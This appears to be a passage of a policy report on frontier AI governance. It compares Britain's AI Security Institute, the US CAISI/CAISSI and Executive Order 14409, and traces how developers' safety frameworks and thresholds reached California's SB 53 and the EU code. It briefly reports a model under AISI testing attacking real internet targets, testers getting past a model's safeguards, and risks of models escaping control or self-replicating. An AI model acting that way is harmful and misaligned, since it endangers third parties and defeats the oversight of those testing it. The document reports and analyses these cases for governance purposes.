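| No proof of safety before release | Early test results, but no right to the developer's own evidence |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Reports of incidents in its own tests |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Warnings to the company and to ministers |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Tests of models that anyone can download, often after release |
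| Inadequate liability and redress | Technical evidence that a court might use |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Very little |

"Irreversible release" mainly concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Once people have copied these files, the developer cannot take them back.

Better testing would narrow some of the gaps but close none. Even the most technical gap, the lack of risk thresholds, needs a political decision. AISI can estimate how much a model would help someone attack a company, but its scientists have no special authority to say how much danger the public should accept. The committee wants government to make such decisions, informed by research and accountable to Parliament.

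The MPs did not think a single law would be enough, so they suggested combining targeted rules for known risks with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. They acknowledged that most of the leading models are developed by firms in the US and China, outside Britain's legal reach. A British right of access might therefore be hard to enforce against a company with few staff or assets in the country, though the company might comply to keep its British customers.

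Governments normally have two months to answer committee reports, so a formal reply was not due until January 2027. Byrne, who chairs the committee, said that Burnham's four principles echoed many of the report's own. Rapid incident reporting and independent verification do correspond to two of the gaps. But Burnham presented his principles as the start of a conversation about global rules during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and did not announce a British law.

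The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was more negative six days later, rejecting mandatory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). Independent experts probably could not verify developers' claims reliably if developers were free to refuse testing.

### Should AISI become the regulator?

PoliticsHome's article argues that if Parliament creates powers to demand access to a model or halt its release, it should give them to AISI, which already has the specialists and the relationships with developers.

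Other proposals would create a new body, though they disagree about what it would do. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants a single regulator to deal with the design of models and enforce what companies have already promised, including testing before release. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) summarises a private bill that Lord Holmes first introduced in 2023. The bill's regulator would coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor risks to the whole system. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says a frontier AI regulator may eventually be necessary. It says that, because the science is still young, there is debate about whether to create one soon or wait for a later bill, perhaps giving ministers interim powers. In a June 2026 Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Harper,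 a former Conservative minister, opposed a single AI regulator and said he would leave the work to existing ones, though he praised AISI.

Developers may be more open with testers who cannot punish them, which is one reason to keep testing separate from regulation. An engineer who is unsure whether a safeguard works might ask AISI to attack it, but would hesitate to ask an agency that could fine the company for the result. A regulator would also be slower to change its tests because of the procedures it has to follow.

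AISI's own mistakes are another reason. In July 2026 a model that AISI was testing attacked real targets on the internet. If AISI had also been the regulator responsible for containing dangerous models, it would have had to decide whether to punish itself. A regulator that approved a model based on its own tests might also be reluctant to admit that the tests were wrong.

The main argument against separation is that Britain has too few experts for two bodies. A regulator that cannot judge AISI's results would have to accept whatever AISI or the developer told it. If it hired its own specialists, it could end up taking them from AISI, which has only a little over a hundred. The two bodies could also both ask developers for the same information, or each assume the other was watching a particular risk.

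Separating AISI from the regulator also protects developers' openness less than it seems to. Developers would soon treat AISI as part of the regulator if it passed on everything it learned, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator would lose the best information in government. Parliament would have to decide which findings AISI must share. It could, for example, require AISI to report serious hazards and incidents but let it keep minor faults confidential long enough for a developer to fix them.

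On balance, a small regulator with its own legal powers and a few technical staff looks better than turning AISI into an enforcement agency. AISI could run tests at the regulator's request, and staff could move between the two. But this arrangement would only work if AISI had a statutory right of access to models. Otherwise, a developer worried about what the regulator might learn could stop sharing models with AISI.

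### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Expertise can also leave government. Matt Clifford was the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit and gave evidence about it to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He later advised the prime minister on AI. In June 2026 Lord Harper cited him in the Lords as "an apolitical official who is experienced in this sector". By September Clifford had accepted a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research.

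On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about this. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), describes Clifford's new job as a global lobbying role and calls the combination "a clear conflict of interest", because much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked:

- what assessment the government had made before letting him keep the chair
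- how it would stop Anthropic from benefiting from commercially valuable information at ARIA
- whether some conflicts were too serious for a chair to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions

She requested an answer by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

The case is weak evidence about AISI, since Clifford did not run it and ARIA does not regulate developers. Onwurah's letter also does not allege that he misused information. But a lobbyist who has advised a prime minister on AI knows which arguments persuade ministers and which officials to call, and Anthropic depends on the British government's decisions about testing and access. He would still have this knowledge if he stepped aside from ARIA's decisions on AI grants. The government could have reduced the conflict by making him choose between the two jobs, though it might then have lost an experienced chair.

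Parliament could help keep AISI independent, but it has had some trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained in September to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when MPs were away. AISI did appear at the October hearing. The delay may only have been poor administration during a busy summer, but a body that relies on developers' goodwill particularly needs outsiders who can question it.

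### Did expertise make a law more likely?

Ministers have repeatedly mentioned AISI when asked about legislation. Soon after it was founded, Michelle Donelan, then the Conservative technology secretary, told MPs that AISI could evaluate models immediately, while the EU's AI Office would not be fully functional for two to three years, according to a UK Parliament transcript. MPs then asked her about a very short bill that would make regulators take account of the government's AI principles. In July 2026, when peers asked about AI legislation, the Labour government pointed to a bill to make regulation support growth and to its "world-leading" institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

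This fits the prediction that testing agreements give ministers a reason not to legislate. But ministers under pressure will mention whatever they are proud of, and they had other answers. When an MP asked in May 2026 whether relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient, the minister pointed first to rules on how people use AI and then to new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. AISI probably made it easier to defend having no frontier AI law, but Donelan's and Narayan's answers do not show that either government would have passed one without it.

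By late 2026 AISI's work was making regulation seem more urgent. The institute had given ministers evidence that AI's abilities were growing quickly and had told the prime minister that people might lose control of the technology. Narayan said that testing was not enough, though he proposed better defences as the solution (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

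The government's main objection to a law had shifted from its own lack of understanding of AI to the risk of losing access to frontier models. On 6 December Reynolds told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He said that losing access to frontier models as a result of regulation would be "counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). This concern is reasonable, because Britain depends on models that foreign companies could launch late or withhold. But it applies much more strongly to a law that slows development than to one that requires incident reports or protects whistleblowers. Avoiding regulation has not guaranteed access either. In September the White House asked American companies to delay sharing new models with AISI.

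More expertise would not remove Reynolds's objection. AISI can tell ministers what a model does, but they also need to know whether a company would give up its British customers to avoid a reporting rule. AISI seems to have made it easier to write a good law and avoid a bad one, but to have had little effect on whether the government would introduce one. The clause in the cybersecurity bill may be the first real test of how useful AISI's expertise is to a regulator. If the clause becomes law, whoever inspects AI companies will need people who know what to look for, and AISI is the obvious place to find them.

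## Did the capacity built in the US last without a statute?

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 without an act of Congress, so the Trump administration was able to change its purpose, replace its leaders and stop it from publishing. This makes the US the best test of whether a state keeps what it learns in a voluntary phase when no law protects the institution that learned it.

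### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department set up the institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. A year later it had around a dozen staff and was testing developers' models before release.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). But a month later, news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency. The administration was targeting employees on probation, which typically lasts a year in US agencies. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced two weeks earlier that she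 was leaving. She wrote that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill, so it would have had no obvious replacement if it had closed.

The institute survived. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI was expected to switch from making AI safer to speeding it up, but it kept testing models.

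CAISI's best-known public evaluations from this period were of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, one published in September 2025 and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026. They compared Chinese models with American ones and described serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. These evaluations show that CAISI still had people who could test models and explain the results. They are weaker evidence that it was independent, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the company could not withdraw access, and the findings suited an administration that wanted the world to use American AI. In 2024, by contrast, the institute had reported that its testers usually got past the safeguards on a model from Anthropic, whose cooperation it needed.

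In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, and dropped him within days. Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days in the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still completing the formalities of joining. A department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to national security. The department may have wanted to keep a developer's influence out of CAISI, or it may have objected to Anthropic in particular.

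His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The story also mentions other departures.

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the order as a pause while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI. It also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. The White House said in August that it had finished the testing framework the executive order called for, but CAISI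 had still not resumed publishing in November.

By then it had become CAISSI. The last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", the term an order had directed the executive branch to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

In October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. White House involvement may have begun earlier. A senior Commerce Department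 official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre, around the time of Burns's brief appointment.

### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. The American institute also had $10 million in 2024/25, so its funding has not grown while models have become much more capable and harder to test. Departures also disrupt a small team more easily. The UK's institute would still have about a hundred technical staff if three senior officials left.

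Britain's institute also has no statute, but it has survived political upheavals and still publishes, so the lack of a statute cannot fully explain what happened to CAISI. British governments of both main parties wanted a strong institute, while Trump's commerce secretary associated the American one with his predecessors' regulation.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system for testing models before release. The NSA is an intelligence agency with expertise in hacking and codebreaking.

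1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at hacking.
2. They decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
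5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer much less. The period also ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Developers can decline to take part, and under a further clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use the order to create a licensing scheme, though Congress could still pass a licensing law.

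The order gives NIST, and therefore CAISI, a much smaller role than the NSA. The three lead agencies only have to consult NIST. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that an intelligence agency will decide which commercial models are covered, rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

The new system also deals only with hacking, while the institute's 2024 tests covered biology too. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

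The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the system could miss dangers if major developers refuse to take part, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or testers have too little time. The order also relies on existing budgets. For example, it requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for information about software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested money for this in the next year's budget.

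However, according to the briefing, participating companies may face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models and what their own testers found. Government testers have not normally seen this information. If the NSA obtains it, the government could learn more from each model than CAISI did.

Participation may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. The same month, Anthropic disabled new models, including Fable 5, after a White House security directive. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal said in PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company to shut off its models. A developer that fears a similar directive has good reason to show officials its next model early. In the bargaining model, the threat of such intervention can make firms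 cooperate even without the threat of a new law.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not release the document, the measures testers would use or the date when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

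Keeping a hacking benchmark secret makes sense, because developers could train models to score well, or badly, on tasks they had seen, and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government considers most serious. But these reasons hardly apply to the framework's basic terms, such as how long testers keep a model, who receives the results and what happens after a bad result. Legislators would need to know those terms to make the framework compulsory or fix its faults.

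### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, executives from six companies met Trump and agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, was not among them.

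The accord has four points. Companies are to:

- monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended
- give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking or entering systems they should not
- have independent outsiders assess their controls
- have an independent committee of the board review internal reports on those controls

The checking therefore falls to outside auditors and each company's own board. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". According to ABC News, his administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, so it is unclear whether CAISSI will have a role. Trump told reporters that the models' complexity made them very hard for outsiders to examine. By then, CAISI had been examining them for more than a year, though it could no longer publish its findings.

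Outside audits could still help the state learn, but only if officials see the results and understand them. A report that goes only to a company's board would inform the company but not the government.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls this path towards self-regulation "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Supporters of voluntary rules can also point to House Speaker Mike Johnson's statement that technological progress had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. The companies agreed to the accord while Congress was still deadlocked.

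Critics such as Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, think only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Johnson's comment can also support the opposite conclusion, because Congress might have kept its ideas up to date if a well-funded institute had been publishing evaluations throughout.

### Did the capacity disappear or move?

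Some critics think the government has lost much of its capacity or handed it to politicians. They told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

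There is evidence for both readings, and it differs between the five parts of regulatory capacity.

| Part of capacity | Evidence of loss | Evidence of a move |
|---|---|---|
| Information | CAISSI publishes no results | The NSA may get early access and details of training |
| Expertise | Two directors and other staff have gone | Senior officials advise the White House, and the NSA has its own specialists |
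| Evaluation methods | The order covers no danger except hacking | The NSA has a new hacking benchmark to develop |
| Legal powers | CAISI had none to lose | The White House got Anthropic to disable models |
| Independence | CAISSI's officials answer to political appointees | None |

The optimistic reading is strongest on hacking, where the government as a whole may well be better at judging what a model can do than it was in 2024. The NSA has far more money than CAISI ever had, and it has staff with the security clearances to compare a model's abilities with what foreign hackers are doing. On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum directing the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the NSA to work with companies on securing advanced AI, possibly through joint tests and research.

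This does not replace what CAISI could do on other dangers, and it creates a new conflict of interest. Mitchell mentions an Axios report that the NSA was already using Claude Mythos Preview in April. An agency that wants a model for its own operations may be a less neutral judge of whether that model is too dangerous for others.

The pressure on CAISI's independence came mainly from politicians, while OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Critics who focus on regulatory capture by companies would have missed the main threat in 2026, although developers may still benefit if the White House silences government testers.

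The new arrangement has no more legal protection than the old one. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, which Trump revoked on his first day. The next president could revoke this order just as easily. The NSA would then keep its staff and benchmark but could lose its early access to models.

### Who can learn from classified results?

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about the halt to publication (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and supported its work on AI. He asked them to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that published evaluations help other researchers build on the work and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

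Under the order, agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer might therefore learn the government's assessment of its model while most legislators do not. Members of Congress can often see classified material, but they cannot discuss it freely with constituents, outside experts or staff who lack clearance. Independent researchers cannot repeat a secret test to see whether it works. Ropes & Gray adds that the NSA's criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards, and that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them.

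The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and set national standards. They also publish the data, which buyers can use and manufacturers can dispute. Such results are also easier to write into law.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a partial remedy. The Federation objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted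 partner, since early access to the most powerful models is valuable and no public rule governs who gets it.

These centres would probably catch technical errors. They would be less useful against political pressure, because they depend on contracts with the department that contains the NSA. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners looks like an easier improvement, because it would reveal very little about how to attack anything.

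Congress could legislate without understanding the classified results. It could pass a law covering whatever models the NSA designates, but it would have to trust the agency's judgement without much ability to check it. It could require the NSA to publish a summary of each assessment, omitting dangerous details. Or it could use a criterion that doesn't require evaluating models, such as revenue. A House draft from June 2026 covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Revenue is easy to check, but it does not show whether a model is dangerous.

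State legislators have even less chance of seeing classified results. They can still require companies to disclose information, as California has done. But in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and the House draft would let the federal government override them for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A state that tried to build its own expertise would run the risk that Congress could make its rules unenforceable.

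### Bills to put the institute in statute

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Several would give the institute a legal basis. In September 2024, before Trump's second term, a House committee approved a bill to create such a centre, two days after the bill was introduced. Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) shows no later action.

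| Proposal | What it would do for the institute | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Create a centre to evaluate AI systems | Approved by a House committee in September 2024, then lapsed |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Create the centre within NIST | Introduced in April 2026 and sent to committee |
| Great American AI Act | Put CAISI in statute and have it certify independent auditors | House draft released in June 2026 |
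| AI Security and Innovation Act | Put the centre in statute and authorise $20 million a year | Approved by a House committee in June 2026 |

BillTrack50's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) describes a broad bill that would also fund research infrastructure. The Great American AI Act is a 269-page draft from a bipartisan group that includes Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would change CAISI's work more than any other proposal, because CAISI would decide who was fit to audit developers. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the draft's rules on audits and transparency as a separate bill, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

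The AI Security and Innovation Act has made the most progress this year. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June, a week after its introduction. There is no sign of a full House vote since. The committee added work on AI agents and on how far AI can do AI research by itself.

The bill would double the centre's budget, to about a quarter of what the UK spends. Obernolte, its sponsor, considered $20 million insufficient. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would also have to approve the money each year, and the section creating the centre would expire five years after the bill became law, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

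The bill would leave testing voluntary and give the centre no power to regulate, as Modern Action's *AI Security and Innovation Act* explains. The bill would protect the people and methods that a voluntary phase produces without ending that phase, which may be why both parties could support it.

A statute of this kind would make the centre harder to abolish, but it might not have prevented much of what happened in 2026. A president could still appoint a weak director, or none, and ask the staff to consult the White House before doing anything controversial. Congress would need to go further to protect the centre's independence, perhaps by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish whatever it safely can. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, so even the more limited statute may have to wait.

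## Whose terms, thresholds and methods went into law?

Critics of voluntary phases expect later laws to use the developers' vocabulary. This is fairly easy to check because dated documents show when a term appeared, who used it next and what it meant when it reached a statute. Developers and people close to them supplied the central idea in California's law and the EU's code of practice. But legislators changed some of the developers' terms a great deal, and other terms came from governments or older industries.

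### From company policy to legal duty

In September 2023 Anthropic publicly committed to a framework for managing catastrophic risks, its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy was an early model for the frontier safety frameworks that other developers later published. It sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed stronger security and safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it could not provide them in time. Anthropic wrote the policy and chose the thresholds. It credited the idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the non-profit now called METR, and also mentioned government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US.

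Five weeks later, just before the Bletchley summit, British officials listed nine processes that a developer's safety policy might include. Six came from pledges that leading companies had made that July. The first process was "responsible capability scaling", which the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described as new and "something several are already putting into action". The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggested that developers set "risk thresholds" in advance, precise enough for different observers to agree on whether a model had crossed one. Developers would tell governments when that happened, and again before release. Officials made none of this compulsory and thought developers were "best placed" to decide which processes applied to them.

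At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They would set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Separately, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

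Some companies did more than others to keep the promise. A table by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covers eight developers and compares their frameworks, where it lists one, with the EU code. It lists frameworks for five but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its old name, Zhipu.

In July 2025 the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turned the framework into a detailed set of duties for developers that sign the code. A signatory must have a "state-of-the-art" framework that:

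- justifies its criteria for accepting risks
- defines tiers of risk and the safeguards that each tier requires
- estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far
- explains whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead

It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

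California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53, which became law that September, that their idea came from the major developers, which had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. They added that not all developers were reporting enough. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

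The law defines this framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's 2023 reply to the British government, had described the company's own policy as "a series of technical and organizational protocols". The phrase may have reached the statute indirectly, since earlier drafts of SB 53 called the documents "safety and security protocols".

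New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The agreed version requires large developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar rules in New York and Illinois.

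Under all of these documents, from Anthropic's policy to the RAISE Act, developers write their own frameworks and set their own capability thresholds. The shared thresholds that 27 countries promised to work on do not appear in the EU code or SB 53.

The laws differ more in what happens if someone outside the company thinks its framework is too weak. Under the voluntary arrangements, no outsider could reject a framework. In the EU, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office can find a framework inadequate and demand changes, and the Commission can ultimately restrict a model. California has no equivalent power. Its attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer fails to publish a framework, breaks it or misleads the public about it, but cannot make the developer adopt a stricter framework.

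California therefore made developers' promises enforceable without specifying what they had to promise. At Seoul, companies said they would not release a model that was too dangerous. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks when deciding on a release. If a developer's framework includes a promise to stop, the developer must keep it, which gives developers a reason to leave it out. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

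### Who came up with "frontier AI"?

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, popularised the term. Eight of its 24 authors, including three of the six main authors, listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

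The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable models that could pose "severe risks to public safety". It avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was using it for a broader category.

British officials adopted the term "frontier AI" but dropped danger from its definition. The Government Office for Science (2023) gives "the government's chosen definition" as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a harmless model qualifies if it is capable enough. The Seoul companies used almost the same words.

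California had already used the word "frontier" in the title of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which is easier to check than danger or relative capability but less directly related to legislators' concerns. The EU's AI Act instead regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

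### What counts as a catastrophe?

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". A paper led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind had already proposed a similar scale of harm in May that year.

California's legislators set much lower thresholds. An early version of SB 53 covered risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law lowered the threshold of 100 people to 50. Its financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than Anthropic's, and a model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm.

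The statute is also narrower because the harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

At least one idea in Anthropic's policy probably made the law stricter. Anthropic measured the danger of a model's answers against what people could find in search engines or textbooks, not against what rival companies' models would tell them. It said that comparing against rival models could lead to a "race to the bottom". SB 53 similarly exempts information that is publicly available elsewhere, unless the only other source is an AI model of the same general kind. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model would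 give it too.

The definition later travelled back to Anthropic, whose 2026 draft for a federal law used California's figures.

Legislators made less use of capability thresholds. Anthropic's policy set a concrete threshold for autonomy, under which a model would reach the next safety level if it succeeded at 50% of a list of tasks related to replicating itself. SB 53 only requires developers to explain the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". Its drafters originally defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but they merged that definition into the one for catastrophic risk.

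Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, comes from military exercises and computer security. It reached AI policy through the White House pledges of July 2023, the British list of processes and the Seoul commitments. The EU's AI Act requires it under the name "adversarial testing". SB 53 does not require red-teaming. Large developers have to say how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but a developer that uses none can comply by saying so.

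### Terms from governments and older industries

Anderljung and colleagues suggested training compute as a first way to identify frontier models, but governments chose the numerical thresholds. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations". Trump revoked the order, but SB 53, a state law, uses the same number and wording.

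The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, ten times lower. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that it covered all the frontier models of the time. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could update which models the law covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Under SB 53, the state's technology department can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

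The term "systemic risk" came from financial regulation, where it means the risk that one bank's failure could bring down others. The EU applied the term to very large online platforms in 2022 and then to AI. In the AI Act, it includes serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The code is narrower in practice. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must assess another risk only if their own process identifies it as systemic. Most of the four were already common in developers' frameworks. On manipulation, the code may instead have influenced developers, since Google DeepMind added that risk to its framework two months after the code came out.

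The EU code also requires "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which are rules for deciding how much risk is tolerable. British officials had suggested such criteria in 2023, noting that they were standard in many other fields. Their example was to accept a risk only if it was "as low as reasonably practicable", a test from British workplace safety law.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before any government had an AI safety institute. It helps organisations find, measure and manage AI risks. Following it is voluntary, but Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed, and a 2025 Texas law gave companies a legal defence that depended partly on doing so. The framework is a good example of guidance becoming law, though NIST developed it through public consultation rather than by testing frontier models.

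Safety cases have not moved from voluntary AI governance into law. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough.

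A safety case demands more of a developer than a framework does. A framework applies to the whole company, while a safety case must show that one system's risks are acceptable. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. A developer that had followed its framework perfectly could still fail, because it would also need to show that the framework's thresholds were low enough.

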